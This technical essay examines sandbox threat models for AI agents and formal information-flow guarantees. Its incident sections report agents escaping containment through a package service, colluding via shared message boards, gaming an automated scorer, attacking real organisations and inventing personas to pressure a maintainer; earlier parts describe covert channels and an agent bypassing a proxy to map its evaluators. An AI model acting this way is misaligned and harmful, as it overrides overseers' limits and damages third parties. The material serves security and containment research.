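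Chinaei's own monitor, ARM, records how each tool call depends on earlier ones. It also records refusals and treats the next tool call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it. ARM has no access to the model's reasoning, so it uses the order of events as a rough substitute. It will therefore flag some calls that the refusal did not influence, and it may miss an agent that remembers a refusal and acts on it later.

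In a test with three attack scenarios, one of them causality laundering, ARM blocked all three. A simpler tracker, which did not follow longer chains of influence, missed all three. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond. The test shows that the method can work, but three attacks are little evidence of how often it would interrupt normal tasks.

Another option is to make the replies less informative. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends that successful and failed operations follow the same steps and take the same time. But a coding agent needs some detail, because it has to respond differently to a missing file and a faulty one. The monitor could give identical replies for forbidden and nonexistent files outside the project folder, and keep informative errors for files inside it.

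### What an agent can learn from inside

Information can also cross a boundary inwards. Gligor gives the example of a payments program that contains a Trojan horse. An outsider with no authority over payments could signal to the Trojan horse through a covert channel and influence which cheques the program prints. An agent with a hidden policy could receive the trigger for that policy in the same way.

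An agent's surroundings can reveal a great deal to it, even without a message from outside. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. They told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside network access, leaving only internal proxies to language models.

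The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the settings. It also worked out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using, and how the internal proxy routed and authenticated requests. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained further for its research, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's work.

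AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means. At one point, AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses. The proxy hid them only if the agent connected through it, and the agent found a way to bypass it.

The agent could find these details without escaping to the host because they were in places it could already read. Nobody had treated them as assets. The researchers had told the agent to look, so the test shows what an agent can find, but not how often one would search unprompted.

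AISI warns that an agent may pass such details to an outside service, either because of an injected instruction or through its own reasoning. It also warns that an agent may realise it is being tested and behave differently, for example by deliberately performing badly. OpenClaw did conclude that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Removing more detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

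### Threat models that leave these channels out

*Sandlock* excludes side channels and kernel flaws from its threat model. This is reasonable for its main purpose, protecting a developer from hostile data while the agent uses the network, but less so if the model itself is malicious. Sandlock keeps untrusted content and network access in separate stages, but both stages run on the same kernel. If the same malicious model wrote the commands for both, it could program one stage to send data over a covert channel and the other to receive it.

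The exclusion is harder to justify in Governed MCP, where Son names the agent as the attacker. Son excludes signals in the size of a tool call's arguments and in the time a tool takes, reasoning that countermeasures such as constant-time padding are separate from the gateway's design. Another component could provide them, but until one does, the security claim doesn't cover argument size, which the attacker controls directly because the agent writes the arguments.

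Chinaei excludes timing channels and most other indirect flows because nobody can fully track information through a model whose reasoning is opaque. That is a good reason not to promise complete tracking, but it is still possible to limit what leaves the system. Metere closed the tested timing channel by controlling when messages went out, which required no knowledge of the model's reasoning.

*Kairos* assumes that the channels it monitors are the only ones to the outside. It treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Some trust in the provider is unavoidable if it runs the model. But in the Cowork theft, the attacker had an account with the provider, and the provider did not collude. *Kairos* needs to assume that no outsider can use the provider's service to receive what the agent sends.

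Airlock, which puts the agent and its supervisor in separate protected machines, closes many routes between the agent and a hostile host. Abdollahi and colleagues state that some remain, including the timing of certain device accesses and competition for shared hardware. They also report that reviews of recent incidents found agents bypassing isolation through side and covert channels. Zhao and colleagues include covert channels in their threat model for AgenticOS, based on call frequency, output size, timing and which interfaces are present. The design must therefore address these channels, but their inclusion in the threat model is not evidence that it has closed them.

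The older argument for ignoring covert channels was that they are hard to exploit. Millen explains that an attacker has to plant a program that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and leaks it slowly to a receiver running at the same time, without setting off alarms. A capable agent makes much of this easier. It is already inside the boundary, may have legitimate access to the data and can write the necessary code, though it still needs a receiver and enough time. Millen also reports that, before such agents existed, the security researcher Bob Morris answered "Yes" when asked whether anyone had really tried to exploit these channels.

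The threat model for the coding agent in its container also excludes timing and other indirect signals. This exclusion matters little at present, because the agent can openly send anything to two addresses. If the developer restricted those connections to a few fixed kinds of request, these covert channels would matter more, and the access token is short enough to leak through even a slow one.

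## When the boundary itself fails

The threat model for the coding agent in its container assumes that the host's kernel, the container software and its settings, and the proxy can be trusted. If one of these fails, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent has little need for covert channels. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents they were testing had acted against real organisations on the internet. OpenAI's agents had broken through the boundary around them, while the agents in the other two cases already had a route to the internet.

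### Attacks that isolation rules out in advance

A designer who assumes that an agent is isolated usually leaves six kinds of attack out of the analysis:

- Flaws in the kernel, which the threat models of Sandlock and Governed MCP both exclude.
- Flaws in the hypervisor, which every design based on an ordinary virtual machine has to trust.
- Flaws in the proxy, or in any other service that the agent may contact.
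- Wrong configuration. A threat model describes the settings that the designer intended, and the machine may have different ones.
- Shared credentials. If every sandbox holds the same credential, an agent that misuses it is hard to tell from the rest, and may be able to change things that the others rely on.
- Cooperation between separate runs. *Bounded Agents* assumes that the adversary cannot act across sessions, and Son excludes collusion between agents through shared memory.

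Excluding an attack is a bet that it will not succeed, and does nothing to prevent it. Suppose a guarantee depends on *n* assumptions, and assumption *i* turns out to be false with probability *qᵢ*. The probability that all of them hold is at least

1 − (*q₁* + *q₂* + … + *qₙ*),

whether or not the failures have a common cause. With six assumptions and a 1% chance of failure for each, that is at least 94%.

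Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for capable agents, and they change over time. An old kernel flaw does no harm until someone finds it, so the risk rises as agents get better at finding flaws, even if the machine hasn't changed. The potential damage also grows as agents are given more access. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access was now routine. A sandbox that was a reasonable risk for the earlier agent could therefore be too risky for the later one.

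### A package service with a route to the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing this kind of work, to measure the tested models' full ability. This left the boundary around the agents as the main safeguard against harm.

The agents got through the boundary and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model, which it had trained to be persistent and never planned to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code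 repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. To install software, they could contact Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI considered this a protection because the sandboxes didn't have to contact public package sites themselves. But Artifactory had to reach the internet to fetch packages, so an agent that could control what Artifactory fetched would also have internet access, making the service what Hardy called a confused deputy.

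The trouble began on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and on 26 June agents gained administrator access to it.

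OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed it. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they knew about and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. The new version came online early on 6 July, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day. Agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July, using another previously unknown flaw they had found in Artifactory.

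On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory. The network controls had worked as intended, but they did not cover what a permitted service might do on the agent's behalf.

The package mirror in the coding agent's setup has the same role as Artifactory had at OpenAI. An agent that could make the mirror fetch any page would have access to the whole internet without violating the guarantee, because every connection from the container would still go to a permitted address.

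### Runs that were not independent

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. It trains some models to delegate work to other agents, but only through a dedicated tool, which these evaluations did not include. The agents still found a way to communicate through Artifactory, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory credential, which let them write files, so they did not need a security flaw to do this. In Lampson's terms this was a storage channel, since every agent could change and read the state of the same service.

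METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the scale. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate, partly because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

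METR notes that Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to keep different users' activity separate. Even before the agents started leaving messages, they could see traces of packages that others had installed. OpenAI had separated the sandboxes from each other but connected them all to a service that lacked this separation.

The number of runs makes independence between them important. Suppose each run, on its own, has probability *p* of finding a way out. The probability that at least one of *N* independent runs succeeds is

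1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is one in 10,000 and there are 10,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one agent gets out is about 63%. A rare event therefore becomes likely when there are many runs, even if they are independent, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. With independent runs, the expected number of agents that get out is one, but if the successful agent can tell the others how it got out, up to 10,000 could do so.

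The agents also shared a reason to look for a way out. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that agents with impossible tasks worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer, and that some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

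Messages on the board changed the behaviour of the agents that read them. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it reasoned that this was outside the task. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. The message had much the same effect as a prompt injection, although it came from another of OpenAI's own agents. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

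Earlier runs still influenced later ones after the rebuild in early July erased the notes on the message board. The agents that set up a new board on 8 July had been through training while the old board and the internet route existed, and OpenAI believes that rewards in training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. On 19 July, agents running yet another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to regain administrator access. A threat model that treats each run as a fresh start assumes that nothing useful remains from earlier runs, either on the shared services or in the model's weights.

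### A known flaw in the kernel

Every sandbox with a shared kernel depends on someone keeping that kernel up to date. On 19 July, agents found that the machine running Artifactory had a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They used the flaw to escape Artifactory's container and take full control of the machine, then gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's research environment.

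In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green harshly criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the service in early July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. A publicly known flaw is much riskier than an unknown one because an agent only has to adapt what others have already worked out.

This failure doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI states that the agents' activity against its own infrastructure was separate and did not contribute to that attack. A patched kernel would have made it harder for the agents to take over OpenAI's cluster, but they would still have had a route to the internet through Artifactory.

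### Alerts that did not stop the run

Many designs count monitoring as a second line of defence, on the assumption that someone will stop the agent once an alert arrives. OpenAI had several chances to do so:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The people who led the response in July did not understand how significant the message board was.
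- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, the team investigating the crash found that agents had taken over Artifactory. The evaluations resumed two days later.
- On 19 July, an alert at 12:03 UTC flagged unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37.

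The June alert is the most informative because the monitoring tool worked and staff correctly identified the cause, but they then decided to let the run continue. A threat model that lists monitoring as a defence should also specify who must act on an alert and how quickly.

Most of the serious damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July happened after the alert. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials and took control of the machine that ran Artifactory.

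OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and more than three weeks after the June alert.

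OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI refined its monitoring methods while studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in a different one.

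### What OpenAI changed

The main changes correspond fairly closely to the assumptions that had failed.

| Assumption | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| The package service is only infrastructure | It removed Artifactory from the environment and barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through any other service |
| Runs are independent | It removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, and is training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources |
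| Known flaws are patched | It is building automated tests that use its own models to look for weaknesses, and requires virtual machines for high-risk code |
| An alert stops the run | Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm |

Under the 30-minute rule, anyone who wants a run to continue must justify it, whereas in June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop one. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the runs could have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a run if nobody responds to the alert.

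These changes haven't closed every gap. According to Green, OpenAI announced in late September that it was pausing further training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training this time, but an agent had again found a way to communicate through a supporting service.

### Boundaries that were already open

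OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents because four of them affected the same organisation.

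Each model had a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, had left the internet connection open, so no model had to break out. The earliest incidents took place in April, and neither company noticed until the review in July.

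The models' behaviour varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. It obtained access to several hundred rows of the company's production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the registry was simulated. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
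- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The people running the tests wrongly assumed that the models were isolated, so they thought attacks could not reach anyone. The prompt repeated this assumption, which led the models to treat real companies as fictional parts of the test. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it also regards the lengths to which Mythos 5 went as "short of ideal behavior".

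Anthropic acknowledges that a check for open connections before the tests began could have found the problem. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in total, all in environments from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That partner's mistake had therefore affected several evaluations, much as OpenAI's sandboxes had shared one package service. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

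AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and the developers' safety filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not nine separate pieces of evidence.

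In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm in its investigation, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

None of the agents escaped from AISI's virtual machines or attacked its internal systems, so what Prasakis calls the south boundary held, but the north boundary barely existed. Separate runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. When every sandbox can reach the open internet, agents can use any public website to exchange messages.

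AISI responded faster than OpenAI. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on the model respecting its boundaries.

A boundary can also be missing briefly at the start of a session. When a user opens a new project folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Anthropic has fixed flaws in which the program acted on the project's settings before the user had answered. The design assumed that nothing in the folder could have an effect until the user agreed. An attacker who had written the project's files did not have to break the sandbox or persuade the user to trust the folder, because the harmful settings took effect before either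 protection applied.

### Was the isolation ever sound?

People have drawn two conflicting conclusions from the OpenAI incident. Some conclude that capable agents can defeat sound isolation, so developers cannot rely on isolation alone. Others conclude that OpenAI built its isolation badly, so the obvious remedy is to build it well.

It is now less clear that the sandbox itself was well built. On 1 July, ten days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a talk on how the company isolates agents. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Bhardwaj argued for small virtual machines over containers and warned that a model might attack the kernel out of excessive helpfulness. Soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, The Stack blamed the package service rather than the design of the sandboxes.

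OpenAI's later report complicates this by describing separate containers for each run and two agents that took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI did not require small virtual machines for all the workloads in this environment until 20 July, which suggests that some had been running without them. The network controls still blocked an agent that controlled its virtual machine, so a stronger sandbox alone would probably not have prevented the attack.

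Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents a live package service was "entirely unnecessary." Keirstead would have agents request packages from an operator or another agent outside, who would place them in a read-only location. Keirstead also pointed out that testers in high-security settings often use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

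A read-only store would have removed both the route to the internet and the place where agents left messages. But someone would have to predict or approve what each agent needs, which is difficult with tens of thousands of agents. Software could handle much of this, but the software that reads the requests would also have to be trusted. OpenAI decided to remove Artifactory, which suggests that the service was less essential than it appeared from its design, though OpenAI still allows some workloads to use a cached internet service.

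In OpenAI's defence, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and it could not have patched flaws it didn't know about. This is a good defence for the first breach, but a much weaker one for what happened after 5 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package service once. It fixed the flaws it had found and put the service back in the same position, which was safe only if there were no others. The defence also doesn't cover the shared credential and the unpatched kernel, which were known flaws.

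Keirstead also suggested that nobody had been monitoring the environment. In fact, OpenAI's report shows that its tools raised alerts in June and July, but the failure to act on them is hardly more reassuring. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. Alabi thinks developers should reassess a long task whenever the agent gains a new ability, and decide again whether it should continue. OpenAI could have done this when the agent gained internet access in May, and again when it gained administrator rights in June.

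The critics have the better case about the attack itself, because sound isolation would have separated the agents on every service they shared, and OpenAI did not have that. But this doesn't show that well-built isolation would have contained the same agents.

A test by the security company Trail of Bits suggests that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills, a conclusion quoted in Schneier (2026), *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded against the virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester blamed the amount of code that a standard virtual machine exposes to attack, which even a harmless feature such as a display increases. The test is stronger evidence of agents' abilities than the OpenAI incident because it targeted the virtual machine itself. However, it concerns off-the-shelf virtual machines,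 and a stripped-down one exposes much less code.

OpenAI's own position is that nobody should assume any single control to be fully robust. It recommends several controls that overlap but do not depend on each other. The reason is clear from the probability that two controls, *A* and *B*, both fail:

P(*A* and *B* fail) = P(*A* fails) × P(*B* fails, given that *A* has failed).

Two controls that run on the same kernel may protect little better than one. If two controls each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a kernel flaw disables them together, both fail in close to 1% of cases. OpenAI now enforces network limits both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and Airlock uses a separate protected machine for a similar reason.

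Independent layers help only if the designer has identified every route out. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI apparently agrees in part, since it is also changing how it trains its models. It found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and harness could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even then, some attempts could still remain across tens of thousands of runs.

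Green raises a problem that sandboxes would not solve even if they never failed. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package cache to leave each other instructions that changed the recipients' behavior. Personal agents could do the same through email, chat or shared documents. If a message hijacks one agent and that agent passes it on, the result is a worm, a program that spreads by itself between systems.

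Each agent in such a chain could stay inside its sandbox the whole time. Its owner could not remove the shared channel, because the agent's job is to read and send messages. According to Green, OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions of this kind, but nobody has yet seen such an attack outside research.

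## Stating the model so that it can be proved

A formal model defines what a sandbox is meant to guarantee, precisely enough that someone can prove or refute the guarantee. Without that definition, it is hard to settle whether the sandbox is sound. Nobody can predict everything a language model might output, let alone prove that it will behave well, so researchers assume it may output anything and prove that the program around it still upholds the guarantee.

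### A proof that ignores the agent's reasons

Suppose the property Φ is that no file outside the project folder has changed, and a monitor checks each action before it runs. The proof has two steps:

1. Φ holds at the start.
2. If Φ holds after *k* actions, it also holds after *k* + 1. Whatever the agent proposes next, the monitor either refuses it, so nothing changes, or has established that Φ will still hold afterwards.

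Neither step depends on how the agent chose its action, so the proof covers a malicious agent as well as a confused one. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* uses this argument for its main theorem. For any sequence *s₀*, *j₁*, *s₁*, …, *jₙ*, *sₙ* of states *s* and proposals *j* that an adversarial model can produce, every state satisfies the safety rules:

*sₖ* ⊨ Φ for every *k* from 0 to *n*.

The theorem assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the model cannot read or alter the monitor. The second step also requires the monitor to determine what an action will do, which is feasible for a bank transfer but much harder for an arbitrary shell command.

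Amazon's L3M, a runtime for agents that write their own tools, avoids part of this difficulty by limiting what an agent can express. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a prompt injection has already succeeded and that the model follows any instructions in the attacker's text. Every file or network operation needs a token that only the runtime can create. Code that tries to open a connection without the network token does not compile.

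L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Eisenach and colleagues prove, for example, that a file tool cannot name a path that leads outside the agent's folders, and that an agent never starts with more authority than the agent that created it. They prove properties of individual checks but no theorem about a whole session, and they argue informally that the checks combine into a secure runtime.

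The parts of an informal threat model all have formal counterparts:

| Part of the threat model | Formal counterpart | For the coding agent in its container |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | A definition of which states are bad or which inputs are secret | Host files outside the project folder |
| Adversary and powers | The words "for every sequence of outputs" | Any command in the container |
| Trusted parts | Assumptions | The kernel, container software and proxy work as specified |
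| Exclusions | Anything the definitions have no symbol for | Timing |
| Guarantee | The theorem | No command changes those files |

Exclusions are the easiest of these to miss because they may appear only as omissions from the definitions, whereas a reader can find an assumption in the theorem statement.

### Two runs and one secret

A recording of one run can show whether the agent changed a host file, but not whether its output depended on a secret. If the agent requests version 2.1 of a package, the choice may be unrelated to any secret, or it may encode part of a password. Finding out requires knowing what the agent would have requested if the password had been different.

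Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned this question into a definition called noninterference. They model a system as a machine whose users issue commands. Each command may change the machine's state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and let ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ be what user *u* sees after the machine has run *w*. Let purge(*w*, *G*) be the same sequence without the commands from users in group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if

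⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦purge(*w*, *G*)⟧ᵤ for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′.

In words, the members of *G*′ see exactly what they would have seen if the members of *G* had done nothing. Suppose a file does not exist at the start, and *G*′ must not learn what *G* does with it. Even after *G* creates the file, the machine must keep reporting to *G*′ that it does not exist.

Goguen and Meseguer separate the policy, which states what must not interfere with what, from the model, which describes the system. The proof shows that the model satisfies the policy. They point out that only the proof is purely mathematical, since someone first has to find out what the users need and describe the system correctly.

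Work on programs usually varies the value of a secret instead of deleting commands. For example, let the secret *h* be 1 if the project contains an unannounced product and 0 otherwise. The public output is the package version the agent requests from the mirror.

| Program | Output if *h* = 0 | Output if *h* = 1 | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always request 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | Holds |
| Request 2.1 if *h* = 0, otherwise 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Fails |

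Both versions are harmless packages from a permitted address, so a monitor that looks at one request at a time would allow either program. Detecting the second program requires comparing runs.

The comparison also gives a way to reason about a malicious model. Treat the model as an unknown function *f* from everything it has read to what it outputs. If it has read *v₀* in one run and *v₁* in the other, then

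*v₀* = *v₁* implies *f*(*v₀*) = *f*(*v₁*),

whatever *f* is. A model that chooses its words at random has the same probabilities of each output in both runs. However hostile it is, it cannot encode a secret that has had no effect on its input. The proof therefore only has to show that the surrounding program keeps the secret out of that input.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, prove a theorem of this kind about an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker may have planted text in an earlier session. Their system gives the agent a placeholder for each piece of untrusted text until a person or a checking model has approved the exact content. They compare two runs, *ρ₁* and *ρ₂*, with the same typed input and the same random choices, but with untrusted text that may differ in any way. If *D* is everything the approval screen displayed, along with the decisions, and *B* is everything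 the agent did, then

*D*(*ρ₁*) = *D*(*ρ₂*) implies *B*(*ρ₁*) = *B*(*ρ₂*).

An attacker who wants to change the agent's behaviour must therefore change something on the approval screen. The proof assumes that the screen displays the content faithfully, and it does not guarantee that anyone will refuse a bad request. Once a user has approved a value for one tool, the agent can also use it with that tool again for a different purpose.

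### Labels for secrecy and for trust

PerMIT protects the agent's behaviour from untrusted text, while the package example is about protecting a secret from an observer. The mathematics is the same for both, and a program can track both kinds of flow by labelling secret data S and untrusted data U. A value can have either label, both or neither, and a value computed from several others gets all of their labels. A message that combines a password with text from a web page is therefore labelled {S, U}. The system refuses to send anything labelled S to a public destination, or to let anything labelled U choose the recipient of a payment.

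Labels are easy to attach when a program copies data and much harder when it makes decisions. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) illustrates this with an example that goes back to Fenton in 1974. The secret is whether an account balance is above a threshold. The program has two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, which both start true and public. If the balance is above the threshold, *tmp* becomes false. If *tmp* is still true, *rich* becomes false. Suppose the system adds the label S only to variables that a secret decision actually changes.

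| | Balance above threshold | Balance not above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| After the first step | *tmp* is false and secret | *tmp* is true and public |
| After the second step | *rich* is true and public | *rich* is false and public |

In both runs, *rich* ends up with the same value as the secret, but with a public label. The program can then choose to send an email only when *rich* is true, and the system will allow it. Each run looks correct on its own. The secret leaks through the assignments that did not happen, which a system that watches only one run has no basis for labelling.

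Strict labels would also block much of what people want agents to do. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the recipient come from the file, so they are untrusted. Real systems therefore need controlled exceptions. Declassification removes the secret label from a value, and endorsement removes the untrusted label.

A narrow exception can limit the damage. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that sorts incoming email and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The category depends on untrusted text, but the program can endorse it, or treat it as trusted, after checking that it is on a fixed list. With eight categories, the sender controls at most 3 bits of the subject line and cannot insert text of their own.

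### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines labels with the split between planner and reader that Rahman and Kim borrowed for their experiment. The planner turns the user's request into a program and never reads untrusted data directly. The reader can only return values, such as a date or an account number. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before each sensitive tool call.

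An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the plan. If the user asked for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. But if the user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan does contain a payment, and the labels have to stop an attacker who controls the file from changing the recipient.

Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of banking task and attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that the plan would not normally contain. In the other 47, the attack could work with the steps already in the plan.

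They also ran CaMeL with and without its policies, using two models. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 of 48 with them. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 completed attack runs without policies and in none of the 588 with them. On these figures, the policies made CaMeL much less useful and prevented few attacks. But AgentDojo is older than CaMeL, so its attacks were not designed to exploit the gaps that the policies close.

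Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, a file told the agent whom to pay, an attack that Debenedetti and colleagues place outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, using three newer models, and reported less favourable results. CaMeL completed between 35% and 60% of the tasks, compared with 63% to 76% for an undefended agent. The worst group of attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one model, but 28% and 36% with the other two. The last two figures are hard to reconcile with the banking results. The models and tasks differ, and the teams may have set up CaMeL differently, so neither set of results settles how secure it is in practice.

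The AgentDyn benchmark has more open-ended tasks, which are harder to plan in advance. CaMeL completed none of them with two of the models and under 4% with the third.

CaMeL has no proof comparable to a noninterference theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks that such a proof would have ruled out. The first is that its interpreter mishandles Fenton's example. The second is in the retry loop, which is ordinary code outside the interpreter and doesn't track labels. When a policy blocks a plan, the loop starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

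### The LLMbda calculus

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues put the whole agent inside one small language with exact rules. The LLMbda calculus (pronounced "L-L-em-da") extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. Its main additions deal with conversations:

- send adds a message to the current conversation.
- recv gets the model's response and runs it as code.
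- fork makes a temporary copy of the conversation, which the program later discards.
- clear empties the conversation.

Conversations have labels too. Once a program has sent a secret to the model, the conversation is secret and so is everything the model returns from it. To prevent leaks like Fenton's, the interpreter also stops the run if a decision that depends on a secret would cause the program to add to a public conversation.

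Stopping a run can itself reveal something, because an observer may notice that no answer arrived. The theorem therefore makes an exception for runs that do not finish. Take two starting points that differ only in things the observer may not see. Let μ₀(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome *q* from each. These may add up to less than 1, since some runs never produce an outcome. The theorem guarantees a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, with

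μ₀(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*.

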